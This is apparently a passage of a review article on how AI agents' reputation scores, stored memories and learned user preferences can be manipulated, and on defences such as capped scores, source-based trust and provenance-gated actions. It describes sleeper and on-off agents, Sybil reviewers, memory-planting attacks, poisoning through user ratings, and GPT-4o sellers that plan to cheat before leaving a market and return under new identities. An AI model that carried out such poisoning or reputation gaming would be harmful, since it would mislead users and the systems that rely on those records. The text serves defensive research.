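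The paper reports a test of a "sleeper" agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content. Its trust fell from 0.902 to 0.249, low enough to block it. However, the test used a version of the beta score that starts at 0.67 instead of the rule above. The reported scores imply that the 100 good operations counted as only about 7 good reports, while the 100 bad operations counted as about 27 bad reports. If each bad operation counted equally, the agent completed about 77 of them before its trust fell below 0.3. The test therefore provides little evidence about agents with long records.

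### Comparing reputation rules under attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, compared eight ways of combining the answers of ten agents working on the same task. Three of the ten were malicious. The researchers tried seven attacks, such as having the malicious agents all submit the same wrong answer or change one arithmetic operation in a correct answer. In the on-off attack, the malicious agents behaved honestly for 30 tasks and attacked on each of the remaining 70.

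The table shows the percentage of programming tasks that the group solved under six of the methods. The averages and worst cases cover four choices of which agents were malicious.

| Method | No attack | On-off attack, average | On-off attack, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83 | 46.0 | 45 |
| TrueSkill | 77 | 62.5 | 51 |
| Beta reputation | 79 | 76.5 | 75 |
| Moving average of quality | 79 | 78.0 | 77 |
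| EigenTrust | 79 | 79.3 | 78 |
| MiniRep | 79 | 81.5 | 81 |

TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, performed worst of the reputation rules. Its weights grow exponentially with an agent's rating, which may have let formerly top-rated agents keep much of their influence. In file-sharing networks, where EigenTrust originated, it gives more weight to ratings from trusted participants, but in this test every agent supplied the same evidence.

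The beta score did surprisingly well, probably because the attackers' records were short. The system also used only the seven highest-scoring agents, so an attacker lost its influence as soon as it fell behind the others. If honest agents score 0.8, an attacker with 27 good results out of 30 drops below them after 4 bad answers, while one with 900 out of 1,000 drops below them after 125. The test also checked quality after every task, whereas a customer might not discover a bad purchase for months.

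MiniRep, the researchers' own method, checks the current answer before deciding how much weight to give it, so a good record alone is not enough to give a bad answer much weight. It also keeps a score for recent quality that falls faster than it rises. An answer worse than the score moves it 30% of the way towards that answer's quality, while a better one moves it only 8%. Two worthless answers halve the score, but it takes nine good ones to recover half of a loss.

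MiniRep's advantage is uneven. Across all attacks on the programming tasks, it beat EigenTrust by only 0.23 percentage points. On mathematics, it beat the best alternative by 7.6 points, but it was already 7.5 points ahead without an attack. The training data for the models that check answers also included on-off attacks, so these results may overstate how well those models would detect an unfamiliar strategy.

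An older design, TrustGuard (Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, 2005), also deals with agents that switch between good and bad behaviour. It weighs an agent's current conduct, its history and the fluctuation in its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compare its updates to the proportional-integral-derivative control described earlier, with current conduct as the proportional term, history as the integral and fluctuation as the derivative.

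A simplified version with invented weights shows what this adds:

score = 0.5 × current conduct + 0.5 × average history − 0.2 × any sudden drop

An agent with a perfect record scores 1. If its next dealing is bad, current conduct falls from 1 to 0, history stays close to 1, and the score drops to about 0.3. The result is nearly the same after 100 good dealings as after 100,000, because history contributes at most half the score.

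However, one honest mistake has the same effect, so a practical system would have to judge current conduct over several dealings, which gives an attacker a few chances to cheat without penalty. This simple version also restores the score almost fully after one good dealing, so it would need a slower recovery, like MiniRep's, to discourage repeated on-off attacks.

### Fake reviewers

An agent can also build a good reputation without honest work by creating fake identities to praise it, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. With the beta formula, ten fake good reports raise a newcomer's score from 0.5 to 0.92.

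The best evidence from a real system concerns ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain and publishing feedback about them. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 155,000 feedback records from three blockchains, from launch to 13 May 2026. The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from another account. Reviewers don't have to show that they have used the agent, and at least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

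The researchers looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. On the Base blockchain, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of them then became inactive.

When the researchers removed the suspected feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no reputation left. Among affected agents on Ethereum that still had other feedback, the median score fell by 11.0 points out of 100. Customers would be most likely to consider the 144 of these agents that had a valid registration and offered a service, and their median score fell by 15.9 points.

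On the other two blockchains, however, the median score rose after the removal, by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Much of the suspected feedback there looks like automated filler spread over many agents rather than promotion of particular agents. Shared funding is only circumstantial evidence, since unrelated users may have withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange. Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether inflated scores led customers to lose money.

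The typical agent in this system has too short a record to be in danger of saturation. Rated agents averaged two to seven records each. If ratings were capped at 100, the median agent would need just one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Posting a rating cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

Even a long record offers little protection if individual ratings have no sensible limits. The standard accepts values as large as 10^38, positive or negative. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records that averaged 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

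### Cheating before leaving, and returning under a new name

An agent can escape a bad reputation if it can register under a new name. The beta formula gives a new agent a score of 0.5, so any agent that scores lower would benefit from starting again. Under *SuperLocalMemory*'s published rule, every new agent starts with full trust, so a blocked agent that managed to register again would immediately regain the right to write.

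An agent that is about to leave also has little reason to protect its score. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, studied this in a simulated online market where an older model, GPT-4o, played both buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $4 for honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 for passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. Buyers could see only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings before buying.

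Before each move, the researchers asked the sellers about their plans. In all five runs, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the market. On average, 63% planned to return under a new identity and 43% planned to exploit the opening rounds, before ratings became visible.

These figures describe plans, and asking about a loophole may prompt a seller to consider using it. Actual cheating was much less common. In an average run, about 46 of 357 sales involved a misrepresented product. Human sellers show a similar pattern, though. Lei and colleagues cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's eBay study, which found that negative feedback rose 44% before sellers left.

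In another version of the market, sellers could guarantee a high-quality product with an $8 deposit. A buyer could challenge the sale for $1, and the seller lost the deposit if the product was not as advertised. A successful challenge turned the $6 profit from cheating into a $2 loss. Misrepresented sales fell to 14 of 462.

A deposit works as well in the last round as in the first because the penalty does not depend on future sales. A seller also cannot use a good record to avoid the penalty. But a deposit requires someone to verify the quality of the product, and deposits made little difference when the researchers sent the sellers messages about a price war. Those runs averaged 8.0 misrepresented sales with deposits available and 9.8 without.

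### When a successful task makes false advice look reliable

A record of past work can also have a reputation. Some teams of agents store the full discussion of each task they complete successfully and reread it before similar tasks. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) tested what a malicious team member could do with such a memory.

Each team had three agents, which discussed multiple-choice questions in two rounds and then voted. The malicious agent helped the team answer earlier questions correctly, but in up to three of those discussions it added a false "correction" that applied only to one future question. The correction did not affect the current answer, so the team succeeded and stored the whole discussion. When the future question came up, the memory system usually retrieved one of these records, and the malicious agent told its teammates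 that the correction applied.

The table shows how often the attack changed a correct answer to the attacker's chosen wrong one. In the last row, an attack counts as a failure if a separate auditing agent flagged the target question or any of the tasks the attacker selected for planting.

| Condition | Reasoning questions | Common misconceptions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker makes the claim directly, without a stored record | 3.6% | 18.1% | 11.9% |
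| Stored record, attacker absent | 22.9% | 60.2% | 49.3% |
| Stored record, attacker points to it | 32.5% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Stored record, attacker points to it, after auditing | 15.7% | 45.8% | 67.2% |

In one medical case, an honest agent recognised which drug was dangerous for a patient with heart disease but followed the stored correction and chose a different answer. When the attacker made the same claim directly, the other agents rejected it.

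Ahn and Chang attribute the difference to the credibility of past success. This is plausible, but the stored claim had other advantages. Agents saw it before the discussion began and may have seen several copies. The attacker also knew the question in advance, which would be unusual outside an experiment. A more selective memory system reduced the attack's success rate to between 22% and 40%. The attack planted at most three corrections, each written for a specific question, so it relied on a few strong entries rather than a gradual push.

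A score based on results would not detect this attack while the attacker is planting the false advice, because the attacker is also helping the team succeed and earning good reports. TrustGuard's measures of current conduct and fluctuation would have the same problem if they were based only on whether the team succeeded. Ahn and Chang recommend checking individual contributions before storing them, since a team can reach a correct final answer even if some of the discussion was false.

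## Can an attacker shift what an agent has learned about a user's preferences?

A reputation score depends on results that someone can check, at least in principle. A recorded preference is harder to check because only the user knows whether it is right, and the user may change it at any time. An agent that accepts every change will also accept an attacker's, but it soon becomes useless if it refuses them all.

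Preferences can be stored in a written profile that the agent reads before it answers, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. A profile usually concerns one user, who can read and correct it, and an attacker has to reach something that this user's agent reads in order to alter it. Weights affect everyone who uses the model, and they change only when the provider trains it again, for example on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An attacker may need only an ordinary account to influence the weights.

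### A limit on simple rules

When a new claim contradicts a recorded preference, an agent can easily check how long ago the old preference was last confirmed and which channel the new claim came through. Neither check reliably shows whether the user's preference has changed, because an attacker can time a planted claim to look like a natural change of mind, and a user may express a real change of mind in a document that the agent treats as untrusted.

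Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that uses only recency and source:

A + R ≥ 1 − δ

Here A is the rate at which the rule accepts false updates from the most effective attacker, and R is the rate at which it rejects real ones. The attacker tries to make planted updates resemble real ones in timing and source, and δ is the smallest total variation distance the attacker can achieve between the two. Fei and colleagues use the same measure in their limit on how well forged notices can be told from genuine ones.

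The rule accepts a fraction 1 − R of real updates and a fraction A of false ones. The difference between those fractions cannot exceed δ, the distance between the two kinds of update. Therefore (1 − R) − A ≤ δ, which is the same inequality as Fei and colleagues' and rearranges to the limit above.

Hossain and colleagues also measured the distance for one attacker, using 480 matched pairs of real and planted updates. It was about 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least 0.665. A plain source filter, which accepts what the user says and rejects everything else, accepted 20.8% of the planted updates and rejected 45.6% of the real ones. These rates add up to about 0.665, so no rule of this kind could have done better on that sample, and using recency as well would not have helped. The distance might be smaller for a different attacker.

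An agent can do better by considering more than a claim's timing and source, such as whether the user has gone back and forth on the point before or whether other remarks support the change. The researchers trained a separate classifier on the full interaction histories to distinguish real updates from planted ones, and its results showed that a combined error of 0.39 or less was possible against the same attacker.

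The agent can also ask the user. In the researchers' model, asking is worthwhile when the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer is less than the error rate of the best decision without asking. They estimate the sum at 0.174 (0.094 + 0.08) and the error rate at 0.332, but call the comparison illustrative because they measured the penalty on a different scale. This reasoning holds only if the attacker cannot tamper with the answer. In the Gemini demonstration described earlier, a user's innocent "yes" triggered a memory write, so the agent would need to say exactly what it is asking the user to confirm.

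### Three timescales, quarantine and questions

CAPTURE, the system Hossain and colleagues built, uses the whole history. A small language model first extracts any claim about preferences, along with its scope and how long it is likely to hold. A trained component called the gate then chooses one of six actions: keep the old belief, add a new one, restrict a belief to one context, replace it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user.

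Beliefs in the three layers mentioned earlier fade at different speeds. After nine days without confirmation, a stable belief, such as a professional identity, keeps about 91% of its confidence, apart from a further adjustment by the gate. A contextual belief tied to one project keeps 41%, and a transient goal keeps 1%. The system overwrites a stable belief only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions or three in one session. The layers also let the system record that a user wants brevity in daily meetings without deleting a preference for detail elsewhere.

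The system quarantines claims that the gate neither trusts nor rejects. It stores them but hides them from the part that writes responses. If later evidence confirms a claim within 14 days, it becomes active, and otherwise the system drops it. In the tests, 58% of blocked attacks ended this way. The confirming evidence must itself pass the gate, so repeating a claim in another suspicious document is not enough. An attacker who can make the second claim look authentic could still get the first one released.

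CAPTURE asks a question when the gate is too uncertain about which action to take, and it is limited to about one question every twelve turns. In testing, 79% of its questions were warranted, and it asked in 70% of the cases where it should have.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attackers

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 episodes of 12 to 20 turns each, with 96 simulated users. Some users really changed their preferences, and others made sarcastic or ambiguous remarks. Attackers planted claims in documents, in summaries, or in text that the user later pasted into the conversation. An attack succeeded only if a later response followed the planted preference.

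| Method | Attacks that succeeded, fixed attacker | Attacks that succeeded, adaptive attacker | Real changes followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent memories | 51.6% | not tested | 85.7% |
| Replace a belief when a new claim contradicts it | 34.8% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| Source filter | 20.0% | 22.1% | 74.1% |
| Transformer trained on the same examples as CAPTURE | 15.9% | 27.9% | 82.1% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 24.7% | 83.5% |

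Against the fixed attacker, CAPTURE was safer than the source filter and better at following real changes. Most of its advantage over the untrained methods came from training on labelled examples, since another neural network trained the same way but without the three layers did almost as well. When the layers were removed from CAPTURE, the attack success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher and the share of real changes it followed was 5.4 points lower.

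The adaptive attacker had CAPTURE's published weights. For each claim, it tried 32 rewordings on its own copy and used the one most likely to get past the gate, which more than doubled its success rate. Rewording barely helped against the source filter, which doesn't depend on the wording. The adaptive attacker's success rate was 2.6 points lower against the filter than against CAPTURE, a difference within the margin of error.

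The filter also did slightly better than CAPTURE on claims planted in retrieved material, letting through 4.8% of them compared with 7.0%. It did worse on text that the user had pasted in, where attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. CAPTURE's advantage there shrank when the attacker adapted, which raised its attack success rate to 38.1%. A source filter is therefore a reasonable choice for a user who rarely pastes in other people's text and can accept an assistant that misses about a quarter of real changes.

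CAPTURE still did better than the filter when twelve outsiders wrote 240 new attacks without seeing the system. Of these attacks, 18.3% succeeded against CAPTURE and 26.3% against the filter. When attacks were inserted into recorded conversations from 40 real people, the rates were 12% for CAPTURE and 15% for the filter, but there were too few participants to tell whether that difference was real.

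Most of these attacks try to get one planted claim accepted, but some repeat a small shift over many turns. Hossain and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem, because a gradual attack looks like a user whose tastes are changing. Gradual attacks made up 21% of those that succeeded against CAPTURE. A fixed attacker succeeded in 11.5% of 192 attempts, or about 22, so only about five of the successes were gradual. The paper does not report how many gradual attempts failed, so these figures do not show whether gradual attacks work better than planting one strong claim.

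### When the user supplies the false claim

A profile can also go wrong without an attacker, when the agent agrees with something the user says and writes it down. Language models are prone to sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. In an ordinary chat the effect ends with the conversation, but an agent with memory can carry it into later ones. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, notes that the user need not state the belief again for this to happen.

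Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, call this persistent sycophancy. In one of their examples, a user insists that discarding belongings is never right and promotes Sentimental Archiving, a method of keeping everything. The agent records this as the user's preferred method. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients without mentioning the method, and the agent writes one that tells them to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

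The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks on HERMES and OpenClaw with 16 models. Each task had a five-turn chat containing the claim, then three neutral questions in a fresh session. Averaged over four measures, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The second rate is above zero because a model may agree with the claim without a saved note. Agents may also tend to save claims they already find convincing, so the note probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Comparing only runs of the same task reduced the gap from 32.5 to 28.4 percentage points.

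In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled preference. In 25.0%, the note left out that the claim came from the user. HERMES saved 23% of claims when the user presented them as opinions, but 74% of the same claims when the user presented them as notes they had written. An attacker whose text reaches the user's messages could exploit this.

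The study found that introducing a claim gradually worked slightly better than stating it all at once. When the attacker stated the whole claim in the first turn, the agent later relied on it in 49.5% of runs with HERMES. Building the claim up turn by turn, or scattering fragments of it through small talk, raised this to at most 53.3%. The agent saved the claim about equally often either way. These chats lasted only five turns, so the results are weak evidence about attacks lasting weeks.

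Newer models did much better overall. With HERMES, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But across the newest models from four companies, later answers still relied on the claim more often in runs with a saved note (40.8%) than in runs without one (16.8%).

Mao and colleagues tested remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. A strong instruction not to save such claims reduced HERMES's failure rate from 35.3% to 29.3%, about the same as in runs where it had saved nothing. Asking the agent twice to correct or delete the note worked about as well, but 75.2% of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so users who ask an agent to forget something should check that it did. Taking the claim back in conversation helped less. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified helped most, but the researchers did not measure how much useful personalisation would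 be lost.

### Tay and its repeat function

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as proof that users can corrupt a model by talking to it. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting praise for Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from its conversations, but also that it would repeat anything a user told it to. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack.

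Much of Tay's worst output seems to have involved no learning. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, attributes many of the offensive replies to Tay's repeat function. In *TayAndYou*, Smerity found that many of the replies that attracted attention were almost exact copies of older tweets, which suggests they came from the original training data. Smerity thought Tay might not have learned from its conversations at all.

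Another report in the AI Incident Database argues that Tay did absorb the trolls' language, because it compared the comedian Ricky Gervais to Hitler in answer to an innocent question. But that reply could equally have come from the original training data, so Tay is weak evidence that users can retrain a chatbot within a day.

### Poisoning a model through ratings

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers did train models on users' ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only send prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it produces a false statement about half the time, and gives a thumbs-up only when it does. If the provider later trains on these ratings, the model may learn to prefer the false statement in ordinary conversations too.

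The researchers simulated this with two small open models and report their main results for one of them, Zephyr-7B. The attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider who checked only overall performance would not have noticed the attack.

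For false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 honest ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. By contrast, a 1% attacker share would move the average in the running-average model by only about 0.01 radii. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings do little to counter the attack because they mostly concern other subjects. The attacker may supply only 1% of all ratings but nearly all of those about one headline. Similarly, a few planted memories can dominate what an agent retrieves about one supplier.

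The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At the doses used in most of the tests, it did not make the model produce the false facts or headlines on its own. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of open answers contained the false content. The model picked up insecure programming habits more easily. After an attack with 200 examples, they appeared in 60% of the code it wrote. The researchers suggest that strengthening a model's existing tendency is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

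The size of the effect also depends on the training method. Most of these results used a method that learns from separate good and bad ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones. The experiments also leave out any filtering that a commercial provider might apply to ratings. They show that hundreds of small inputs can lastingly change a model, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial one.

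Ratings and other feedback can also change an agent without changing its weights. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines agents that use feedback to rewrite their own skills. In these agents, poisoned feedback ends up as text that the agent keeps using. The owner can at least read that text, which they could not do with a change in the weights.

### GPT-4o and honest ratings

In April 2025, an OpenAI update, not an attack, made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreement.

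The ratings were only part of the cause. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, it saw a user's stored memories make the flattery worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

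OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The update generally did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they could share the bias that the new reward had introduced. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

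OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Because OpenAI still had that version, it did not need to work out which ratings had caused the problem.

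## Does capping the influence of each write and each source work?

OpenAI could restore an earlier model because it noticed the problem within days. If an attack goes unnoticed for months, an agent needs protection already in place, such as a limit on how far an input can move its stored state. Designers can limit the stored value, its rate of change, the weight of one write, or the total influence of one source. They can also pause updates while the evidence is in doubt. These limits suit numerical scores, but for text, the stronger results come from limiting what a memory from an untrusted source can make the agent do.

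### Limiting the total

In the supplier example, the agent adds 1 for a good review, subtracts 2 for a complaint, and skips its checks while the score is 10 or more. After 100 planted reviews, capping the score at 10 reduces the number of complaints needed to restart the checks from 46 to one. But that complaint only lowers the score to 8, so two more planted reviews bring it back to 10. If the supplier gets one genuine complaint a week, an attacker can keep the checks off nearly all the time by promptly planting two reviews after each complaint.

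A cap of 9 would prevent this, but then no supplier could earn an exemption and the score would be pointless. A higher cap slows recovery; at 20, it takes six complaints to restore the checks. A low cap also treats a supplier with 1,000 honest reviews the same as one with ten, so a single false complaint from a competitor affects both equally.

The result also depends on the order of events, because saturation arithmetic keeps every result within fixed limits and discards anything beyond them. Suppose a supplier's score starts at 0 and must stay between 0 and 10. The supplier receives twelve good reviews and six complaints, which would cancel out without the limits because each complaint counts twice as much as a good review. If the reviews come first, the score rises to 10 and the complaints then bring it down to 0. If the complaints come first, they have no effect because the score is already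 0, and the reviews then raise it to 10. The same evidence can therefore leave the checks on or off, and an attacker can turn them off by adding good reviews after the complaints.

The software could keep the score from depending on the order of writes by storing the full total and applying the limit only when it reads the score. But then the total can grow far past the limit, as it did without a cap, and take a long time to come back down. With a single running total, the designer must choose between quick recovery and a score that doesn't depend on order.

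### Limiting speed and single writes

A limit on how fast the score can change slows an attacker down. If the score can rise by at most 1 a week, 100 reviews posted in an afternoon count as one, and the attacker needs ten weeks to switch off the checks. Someone may notice in that time, but a patient attacker still succeeds. The limit should apply only to increases, because otherwise a hundred complaints in one week would lower the score by only 1. MiniRep's quality score likewise falls faster than it rises.

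A limit on each write stops one extreme input from deciding the outcome. On the agent registry described earlier, for example, a single huge negative rating could wipe out a long record, and restricting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would prevent such a rating. The limit would do little against a slow push, because each input is of ordinary size.

Text has no natural unit of weight to cap, so some systems instead decide whether to store each entry. In *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score each candidate memory on its likely usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type, and store it if the weighted sum passes a threshold. They designed this to improve memory quality and did not test it against attackers. Some of the factors could help an attacker. The system measures support by word overlap with the conversation,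 so a false claim might look well supported if the conversation includes the document it came from. The most influential factor favours lasting preferences and statements of identity, and many of the false memories in the sleeper study were worded that way.

### Limiting each source

If each source can add at most 2 to a supplier's score, 100 reviews from one account count as 2, and the attacker needs five accounts to reach 10. This cap directly limits the attacker's share, but only if identities are expensive to fake. A rating cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum, so posting one from each of five accounts would cost about 28 cents. If every reviewer first had to make a verified $50 purchase, the five purchases would cost $250.

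*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that fake identities can saturate any process that uses the number of agents as a signal. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that agents write together, gives every new identity a small fixed weight, so the influence of fake accounts grows only in proportion to their number. But a program can create thousands of fake accounts, and if a newcomer has a hundredth of an established member's weight, 1,000 of them match ten established members. The protocol also makes newcomers wait before they gain influence, but the paper concedes that this is a weak barrier against a patient attacker.

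Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, calculate how much protection such a cap gives a shared memory. Each identity can endorse an entry once, and an entry becomes available to everyone without further checks after N endorsements. If the attacker has f fake identities and each honest reviewer spots a false entry with a probability of at least q, the chance that the false entry gets through in one attempt is at most

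(1 − q)^(N − f) + the chance that a review panel wrongly clears it.

With N = 14 and q = 0.8, an attacker with 4 fake identities needs ten honest reviewers to miss the problem, and the first term is about one in ten million. With 12 fake identities, the term rises to 4%. With 14, the attacker doesn't need any honest reviewer to miss the problem, and the bound no longer guarantees any protection. The formula shows how well the cap works for a given number of fake identities, but a separate mechanism has to limit that number.

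Even honest, separate identities may all repeat the same evidence. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had language-model agents write up to 32 reports on the same document and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting range of estimates contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32, when the range was far too narrow.

Bara shows how to discount such reports in a simple statistical model where each pair has the same correlation ρ. In that model, m reports are worth only

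m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, 32 reports count as 1.94, and no number of reports from that source can count as more than 2. The formula amounts to a cap on each source, but the software must know which reports share a source. Comparing their wording is a poor guide. In Bara's experiment, a method that grouped similar reports responded strongly to changes in presentation and hardly at all to a fourfold change in the number of real sources. The model can't reliably supply the answer either, because, as Dash and colleagues point out, it may lose track of where content came from once several sources share its context window. The software therefore has to record the source when the content arrives.

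### Pausing updates

A pause can close one of the gaps left by the cap on the total. After a complaint about a supplier, the agent could stop counting good reviews until someone has investigated, so two new planted reviews would not undo the complaint. The pause should block only changes in the risky direction, as the better anti-windup methods do, so that further complaints still count.

A competitor could abuse pauses by filing repeated false complaints to keep a supplier's score frozen. Jiang and colleagues faced a similar problem with disputed entries in their shared memory. Deleting an entry at the first objection would let an attacker destroy useful knowledge, so an objection only flags the entry and stops its promotion. Users can still use the entry if they confirm it themselves. A panel of up to 31 later users then votes on it, and it takes 20 votes to clear the entry or 12 to remove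 it. In a community of only 12 agents, a disputed entry could never get the 20 votes needed to clear it, so it might stay frozen indefinitely.

### Letting the source set the limit

In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested a cap based on provenance against a flood of false writes. Such a flood is closer to a slow push than most attacks in the literature are. The memory stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as which database a project uses. Each new statement shifts those probabilities according to its reliability, a number from 0 to 1.

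Judging reliability from the wording is risky, because an attacker chooses the words. Singh's software gave an average reliability of 0.96 to false statements that used words like "Confirmed" and "verified", but 0.25 to hedged ones. Singh therefore scores the source and the wording separately and uses the lower score, so that confident wording can't raise a statement's score above its source's.

The table shows how often false statements replaced a true value that four trusted statements had established. Singh set the trust of the attacker's channel at 0.2.

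| Update rule | 1 false statement | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the latest value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Use the lower of source and wording trust | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These were simulations of the update rules, without a language model reading or writing memories. With source trust up to 0.5, the protection held at any volume, but it failed above about 0.55.

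The sharp boundary follows from the update rule. With two possible values, a statement of reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by r/(1 − r). At 0.5 that factor is 1, so no number of statements changes the odds. At 0.6 it is 1.5, and 22 false statements outweigh four honest ones with a reliability of 0.9. Reducing a statement's weight to a small positive value therefore only increases the number of writes the attacker needs, while reducing it to zero stops the build-up.

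Below 0.5, the rule treats a statement as evidence against what it claims. At 0.2 the factor is 0.25, so each false statement makes the true value more likely. Taken literally, the rule would also let an attacker discredit a true fact by repeating it through a distrusted channel. It would be safer to give statements from such channels no weight.

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tried a softer approach that ranked memories from untrusted sources lower when the agent searched its memory. The attack planted three plainly worded false statements for each question, about 1.2% of the memory in total, and reduced correct answers from 85% to 30%. The ranking adds up several terms, including similarity to the question and trust in the source. With the other terms equal, a trusted memory beats an untrusted one only if the untrusted one's lead in similarity is less than

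0.7 × trust weight / similarity weight,

where 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two. With the product's default weights, this comes to 0.175. The planted statements imitated the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. A higher trust weight raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%. But when the records containing the answers came from untrusted sources and there was no attack, the same setting reduced accuracy from 86% to 4%.

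Karunanidhi concludes that no weight in this formula works well, and suggests capping the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted sources. The cap is untested and would have to be strict. In the undefended test, about three of the 15 memories the agent retrieved per question were planted, so a cap of three would have changed almost nothing.

### Limiting what a memory can authorise

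*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) separates what an agent may read from what it may act on. In its system, TMA-NM, software outside the model labels each memory by the channel it arrived through. The agent can use an untrusted memory in an answer, but can't take the key detail of a consequential action from it, such as the recipient of a payment, unless two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user authorises that exact action. Anything the agent derives from untrusted content keeps the untrusted label, even if the new wording looks harmless.

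Under this rule, a hundred outside reviews have no more authority than one. The purchasing agent could read them, but it could skip its checks on a supplier only if, for example, the company's payment system and warehouse records both showed that the supplier was reliable.

Louck compared five classes of defence on eight models. Some attacks were direct, and others first disguised where the content came from, which Louck calls laundering. In a laundering attack, the agent might summarise the content in its own words, a trusted tool might repeat it, or several planted items might appear to confirm one another. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

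| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack (average of the three routes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage tracking (recording which memories derive from which) | 0% | 47% |
| Permission rules for a single session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Lineage tracking resisted planted items that confirmed one another. It failed when planted items came through summaries or trusted tools, because the link to the untrusted source was missing or looked trustworthy.

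Louck represented each class by a fixed rule instead of running the finished products, and some of the failures follow directly from those rules. For instance, the permission rules assumed that stored memory was clean. The results are therefore better evidence of the logic of each approach than of how often a particular product would fail. But a separate test with a language model as the content judge supports the conclusion about content scoring. At the best setting that kept laundered attacks below 5%, the agent could carry out only a third of legitimate actions.

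### What the machine-checked guarantee covers

Louck also described the system in TLA+, a formal language that lets a program check every state a model can reach. The program checked the property that no untrusted memory causes a consequential action without either two independent trusted confirmations or a fresh authorisation from the user. It found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions. It also confirmed that no single step breaks the property from any state that meets a set of basic conditions. Louck argues by hand that the result extends to any number of memories and sessions, which matters for defending against a slow push.

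The guarantee assumes that the software labels every channel correctly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, identifies this as an open weakness of defences that rely on origin. The software must also know which memory supplied the detail the agent used. Some of Louck's tests relied on matching text to identify that memory, and an attacker could evade the matching.

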